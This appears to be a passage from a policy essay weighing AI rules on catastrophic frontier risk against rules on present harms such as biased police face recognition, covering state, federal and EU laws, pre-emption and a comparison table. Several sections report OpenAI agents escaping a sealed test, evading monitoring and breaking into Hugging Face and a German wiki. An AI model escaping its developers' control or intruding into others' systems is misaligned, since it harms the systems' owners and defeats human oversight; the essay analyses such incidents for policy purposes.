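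California has the most important American law on frontier models. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models at release. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report dangers, and each violation can cost up to $1 million.

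SB 53 is much milder than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. So California had considered and rejected a kill switch two years before Lieu and Moran proposed one.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the rest close to California's law. The law still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it takes effect in January 2027. Industry pressure weakened the law even though it addresses catastrophic risk, so concern about AGI does not give a bill much protection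 from lobbyists.

Among other duties, the European Union's AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose models to summarize the data used in training and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

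A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, and its drafting gives critics of AGI policy one of their better examples. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that signatories had to assess. The final version, from July 2025, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination now falls under a looser duty to consider other dangers, including those to fundamental rights. The code therefore kept loss of control, a concern closely tied to AGI, on the list but removed discrimination, a present harm. The change matters less than it seems because the AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through separate rules for high-risk uses.

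### The record on present harms

The rules for high-risk uses have fared worse than the rules for general-purpose models. They cover AI that employers use to choose workers, banks use to assess borrowers, and police use to search recorded images for a face. They were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027.

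The postponed rules include the two closest to Jalil Richardson's case. Two competent people would have to confirm a face match separately before anyone acted on it, though countries may exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Police could not base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone. Both rules resemble the one that Robert Williams's lawsuit won in Detroit.

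Europe has kept some stronger protections. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except in limited cases, such as searching for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Both bans took effect six months before the duties for general-purpose models, so Europe regulated these current uses of AI before the more distant danger.

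American limits on face recognition are mostly local. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019, and more than a dozen other cities followed, including Boston and Minneapolis. Some places later relaxed their limits. Virginia's legislature nearly stopped local police from using face recognition in 2021, then allowed it again with conditions in 2022, the same year New Orleans loosened its ban. In May 2022, Reuters attributed the shift to rising crime and lobbying by companies that sell the software. ChatGPT did not appear until that November, so fear of AGI cannot have caused the shift.

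Congress has never passed a general limit on police use of facial recognition. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed a federal moratorium in 2020, and Lieu's 2022 bill would have required a warrant for many searches. Neither became law, whether Democrats or Republicans controlled Congress.

Colorado tried to address discrimination more broadly. A 2024 law required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They also had to assess the effects of their systems and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. After businesses complained about the cost, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and in May they replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination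 and relies on notices, explanations and human review.

Laws to protect children have done better. In October 2025 California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots with specific protections for minors. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to keep sexual content from them. People injured by a violation can sue. The day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which he thought might keep children from using such products at all. Later that month Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsor the testing bill for advanced AI, introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors.

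### The fight over state laws

Pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, threatens state laws on both frontier models and present harms. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, after objections from state officials and from legislators who wanted to protect children and musicians.

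In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's law as one that might force AI models to give false answers. He said the national law he wanted should leave states' child-safety rules alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Lieu's office replied that only Congress can override one in this way. But the threat of a lawsuit can make a legislature more willing to retreat, and Colorado's did so five months later.

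The 2026 bills tied federal safety rules to limits on the states. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act, as they introduced it in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

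The election may already have changed the terms. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not yet a new bill, that would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu also says he would reject federal standards that stop states from going further. Trahan could ask for more in November than in July because her party was about to take control of the House, though the criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft in October may also have made pre-emption less attractive.

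### Why some rules advanced and others didn't

Fear of AGI explains few of the setbacks to rules on present harms. The Commission said it delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed were late. It was also under heavy pressure from industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but the Commission kept the general-purpose rules on schedule. Someone worried that discrimination is being neglected could fairly complain about that choice, but the Commission had a practical reason for it, since the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready and the standards for high-risk systems were not.

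Partisan change matters more in Washington. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which addressed bias and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. In April he told federal agencies to stop enforcing, as far as they could, rules against policies that unintentionally harm one racial group more than others. Those rules are especially useful against biased software, which can discriminate without anyone intending it. The administration later returned to frontier models but not to bias, with its June 2026 order, the voluntary review and the Accord. It had opposed that kind of civil rights enforcement since long before AI agents broke into computers.

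The number of organisations a rule affects probably matters too. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a handful of very large developers, some of which already published similar safety plans. Colorado's original law applied to employers, banks, landlords and insurers as well as to the companies that supplied their software. Each had a reason to ask for a delay, and many were local businesses that legislators knew. A rule against algorithmic discrimination would face this opposition regardless of any concern about superintelligence.

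Illinois regulated one of the same harms less expensively by amending its existing human rights law. The amendment, which took effect in January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants and requires them to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. It covers only employment. It also does not require the yearly assessments that made Colorado's law expensive, so a rejected applicant may still struggle to prove that the software was at fault.

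## Which measures serve one concern, both, or set them against each other

Lawmakers who don't want to rank AGI against current systems often say they can deal with both. In 2023 Okezue Bell, a student activist, and Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI* (The Hill) that the quarrel between people focused on AGI and people focused on current systems had led to inaction. They asked for rules on discrimination, auditing and transparency, which they expected to help against later dangers too.

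Whether one rule can address both concerns depends on the kind of rule. The table tests each measure against two cases. In the first, police search a database with a program that produces far more false matches for Black women than for white men. In the second, a frontier model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers, as happened in July 2026. "Yes" means the measure would prevent the case or expose it soon enough to prevent a repeat.

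| Measure | Biased face matching by police | Frontier model that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, if police must act on the results | Partly; the July escape began in a test |
| Incident reporting | Yes, after the first known case | Yes, if the duty covers unreleased models |
| Outside audits | Yes, if auditors check police practice as well as software | Partly, if auditors can inspect security |
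| Liability | Yes, if the victim learns about the match | Yes for a break-in, no for a catastrophe |
| Compute thresholds | No | Only if the model is above the threshold |
| Bans on particular uses | Yes, if the ban covers database searches | Mostly no |

### Testing before release

The National Physical Laboratory's tests measured the bias in the British police program, but police leaders had gone back to a looser setting after learning of the problem. Testing is not enough unless someone has to act on the results. A law would need to set a maximum gap between groups and require testing at the threshold police use.

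Tests of frontier models often measure what people can do with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a biological weapons test in which novices work through a simulation of an attack's main steps, some with the model and some without. If 10 percent succeed without it and 25 percent with it, the model has made success two and a half times as likely. That result would not show whether the model might escape human control.

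To find that out, testers have to give a model some opportunity to break the rules inside a sealed environment. OpenAI's agents got out of roughly this kind of exercise. A legal duty to test before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack started in the test. The law would also have to regulate how secure the tests are.

### Incident reporting

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents ran on two models, one of which OpenAI had not released.

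California already had a reporting law, but state officials said the escape did not meet its threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

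European law did better. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the escape, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the AI Act, but they warn that future escapes may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the duties on developers of the most powerful models begin once a company puts a model on the market. A company whose unreleased model escaped could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a sealed test and affects real systems.

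The same Act has a separate reporting channel for high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. The Commission's draft guidance for that channel gives the example of biometric identification that often misidentifies people from certain backgrounds, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Violations of rights count only if they are serious and on a large scale, so a single wrongful arrest might not qualify. The channel will also be little used until the postponed high-risk rules apply. Even so, the Act shows that one statute can require reports of both kinds of failure if it defines each separately.

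Someone also has to notice the incident. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. Police may never learn that a match was false, or may have reasons not to look. A good reporting law would therefore accept reports from victims, defence lawyers and researchers as well as from developers and police.

### Outside audits

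Testers examine a product, while auditors examine how an organisation uses and controls it. An auditor in a police department could pick 200 facial recognition searches at random and check which similarity threshold officers used, who reviewed the matches, and what other evidence they had before making an arrest. She might find careless line-ups even if the software had no bias.

Auditors need good access to AI companies. An auditor with access to the network could have found the faulty configuration that connected Anthropic's supposedly simulated tests to the internet. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic that relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, so a reader with only the published report could not have done the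 same work. Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but it could withdraw that access unless a law required it.

The House draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI agent can break into a company between audits, so they would be better at checking permanent safeguards than at catching a particular escape.

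An auditor who measures error rates by race does not learn whether a model can reach the internet. Legislators could still write one set of rules on auditors' independence, their right to see records and the penalties for misleading them, and apply it to both police departments and AI companies.

### Liability

Robert Williams's lawsuit changed how Detroit police use face recognition, but the city paid, not the software's developer. If legislators want developers to reduce bias, they have to make developers liable as well. Lawsuits also work poorly for small harms. If police question a man for an hour after a false match, he has suffered an injustice, but few lawyers would take his case.

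Liability can also apply to loss of control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, blaming a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state's frontier law will give him limited help because legislators dropped its liability provisions before passing it, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

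Because a company can't lose more than it is worth, liability may not persuade it to take even a worthwhile precaution against catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion in damage, and a precaution costing $5 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent expected damage of

0.0005 × $100 trillion = $50 billion a year,

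ten times its cost. But the company's own losses stop at $1 trillion, so it would save itself only

0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million a year,

a tenth of the cost. A company that cared only about its own losses would not buy the precaution.

Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because insurers would charge careless developers more, but insurers can go bankrupt too. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages after near misses, so that a company pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. This would fit the attack on Hugging Face, but it depends on a smaller accident happening before the large one, and courts could not award damages after human extinction.

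### Compute thresholds

Police face-recognition software falls far below any compute threshold meant for frontier models. Processing one photograph in training might take 70 billion operations, and a developer might use 300 million photographs, counting repeats. The total is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly one five-millionth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold low enough to include this software would also include many harmless programs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and leaves them partly to other regulations.

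Compute thresholds have also begun to miss frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the attack on Hugging Face unregulated, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to affect it more than most of its competitors. If algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, lowering the threshold would delay the same problem by about 15 months.

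OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It also can't be used to regulate face recognition software, which does not predict text.

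### Bans on particular uses

A city can ban police face recognition without knowing how biased the software is, but the ban has to cover the ways police use it. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* recommends, as one model, a 2019 bill that would have required federal officers to get a court order before using the technology to track someone in public over time. The bill would not have helped Robert Williams, because his case involved local police and a single search of stored photographs.

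Bans on particular uses of AI do little to prevent an escape, because nobody at OpenAI chose to use its agents against Hugging Face. They can limit the damage by keeping AI out of places where a failure would be disastrous. Senator Ed Markey's bill to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons, which Bell and Rotenberg support, would do this. The Sanders–Casar ban instead forbids companies to develop a kind of system.

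### How work on one concern could help the other

A measure aimed at one concern may indirectly help the other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI can be an "existential risk factor", something that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

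Current problems with AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely in several ways. Social media software promotes posts that make people angry, which can divide voters and leave a divided legislature less able to act against any large danger. Competition between countries tempts developers to neglect safety, and they may still be doing so when someone builds AGI. AI surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

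Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that these paths are plausible but do not estimate how likely they are, so a legislator can't tell from their work whether a rule on surveillance would reduce existential risk more than a rule on frontier models. The danger from surveillance has little to do with bias. A dictator would want software that recognises everyone equally well, so correcting its errors on Black women would make it both fairer and more useful to him. This argument supports limits on police use much more than bias testing.

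They also argue that weak control of current systems is a bad sign for the future. If democracies with strong courts often fail to protect people's rights in their own surveillance programmes, they may not cope with more powerful technology. The White House council took a more hopeful view in 2016, expecting institutions built for present harms to prepare governments for later ones.

There is some evidence that institutions built for current AI can help with more advanced systems. When the American government wanted an institute to test advanced models in 2023, it put the institute inside NIST, which had been testing face recognition for about two decades. But institutions can also carry over the wrong assumptions. The EU's AI Act treats AI largely as a product, and product rules usually apply once something is on sale. That is reasonable for face-recognition software, which does harm only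 when someone uses it, but it fits frontier models poorly because they can do damage during development, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Where the two aims conflict

Governments have few people who understand AI well enough to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute gave up work on bias to focus on more extreme dangers. The two kinds of testing need different skills, so a statistician who measures false match rates could not simply move to testing whether models escape. The two concerns compete mostly for salaries and for the time of the few legislative aides who understand either subject. Larger budgets would ease this conflict more than the others.

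Pre-emption is harder to resolve, because gaining federal rules on frontier models may mean losing state laws. The June draft's three-year override applied to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It did not cover laws on how people use AI, so limits on police face recognition would probably have survived. But it would have blocked a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, even though unrepresentative data are one cause of bias.

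People worried about catastrophe also disliked the trade. The draft would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum.

Pre-emption can also trade protection against one present harm for protection against another. That same month the White House offered to support federal laws on children's online safety and unauthorised digital copies of people in return for blocking state AI laws, as Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Under such a deal, children and performers could gain federal protection while job applicants lost state protection against biased software.

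The two sides may also disagree about openly released models, which anyone can download. People who fear loss of control want developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once thousands of people have copied it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. But researchers who study discrimination benefit from open release, because they can test a model on any data they like and publish the results without the company's permission. A partial solution would be a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for outside testing, as they do with face-recognition programs at NIST, without having to release them to the public. Critics who distrust whoever chooses the testers would still prefer open release.

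A pause in frontier development would leave current systems running. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. The company keeps earning money, which makes a slowdown more affordable. But a company with spare chips and no new model to train has a reason to sell more of what it already has, including to employers and police. Face-recognition developers, who need little computing power, would not have to slow down. A pause would give legislators time to deal with these products, but would not require them to do so.

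### One committee, one bill

If a congressional committee had enough staff to write only one bill before the session ended, supporters of the priority argument would want it to cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, even if their models fall below a compute threshold. The bill would require developers to report within 72 hours whenever a model got into someone else's system without permission, including during tests. Outside auditors would inspect the security of dangerous tests beforehand, and a federal agency could stop the tests.

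Critics who put present harms first would write a bill limiting how police use face recognition. It would forbid arrests based on a face match alone and require other evidence before a line-up, as Detroit now does. Police could use only software and settings that independent testers had approved for every demographic group, and would have to tell defendants about each search. Congress could make these rules a condition of federal grants to local police.

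The obvious compromise is an incident-reporting bill that covers both concerns. One office would receive reports of models that escaped their developers' control and of people whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The bill would produce the evidence that each side lacks, but it would not prevent a first escape or further wrongful arrests. AI companies and police unions might both oppose it.

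The committee could instead combine the two full bills, if it had the staff. Suppose each would have a 30 percent chance of passing alone. A member who values them equally should prefer the combination to either bill alone if its chance of passing is above 15 percent. A member who thinks the frontier bill is worth 20 times as much should prefer the combination to the frontier bill alone only if its chance is above 0.30 × 20/21, or about 28.6 percent. She would accept almost no extra opposition to add the police rules, even though she thinks they are good.

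States and cities can restrict how their own police use face recognition, and some already do. California regulates frontier developers, but a state cannot negotiate with China or direct the national security agencies. Federal staff would therefore probably achieve more by working on the frontier bill, as long as it did not override state face recognition laws. That would not help someone arrested in a state without such a law. Critics could reasonably ask the committee to add Detroit's rule against arrests based on a match alone, which would take only a paragraph but might lose the votes of members close to the police.
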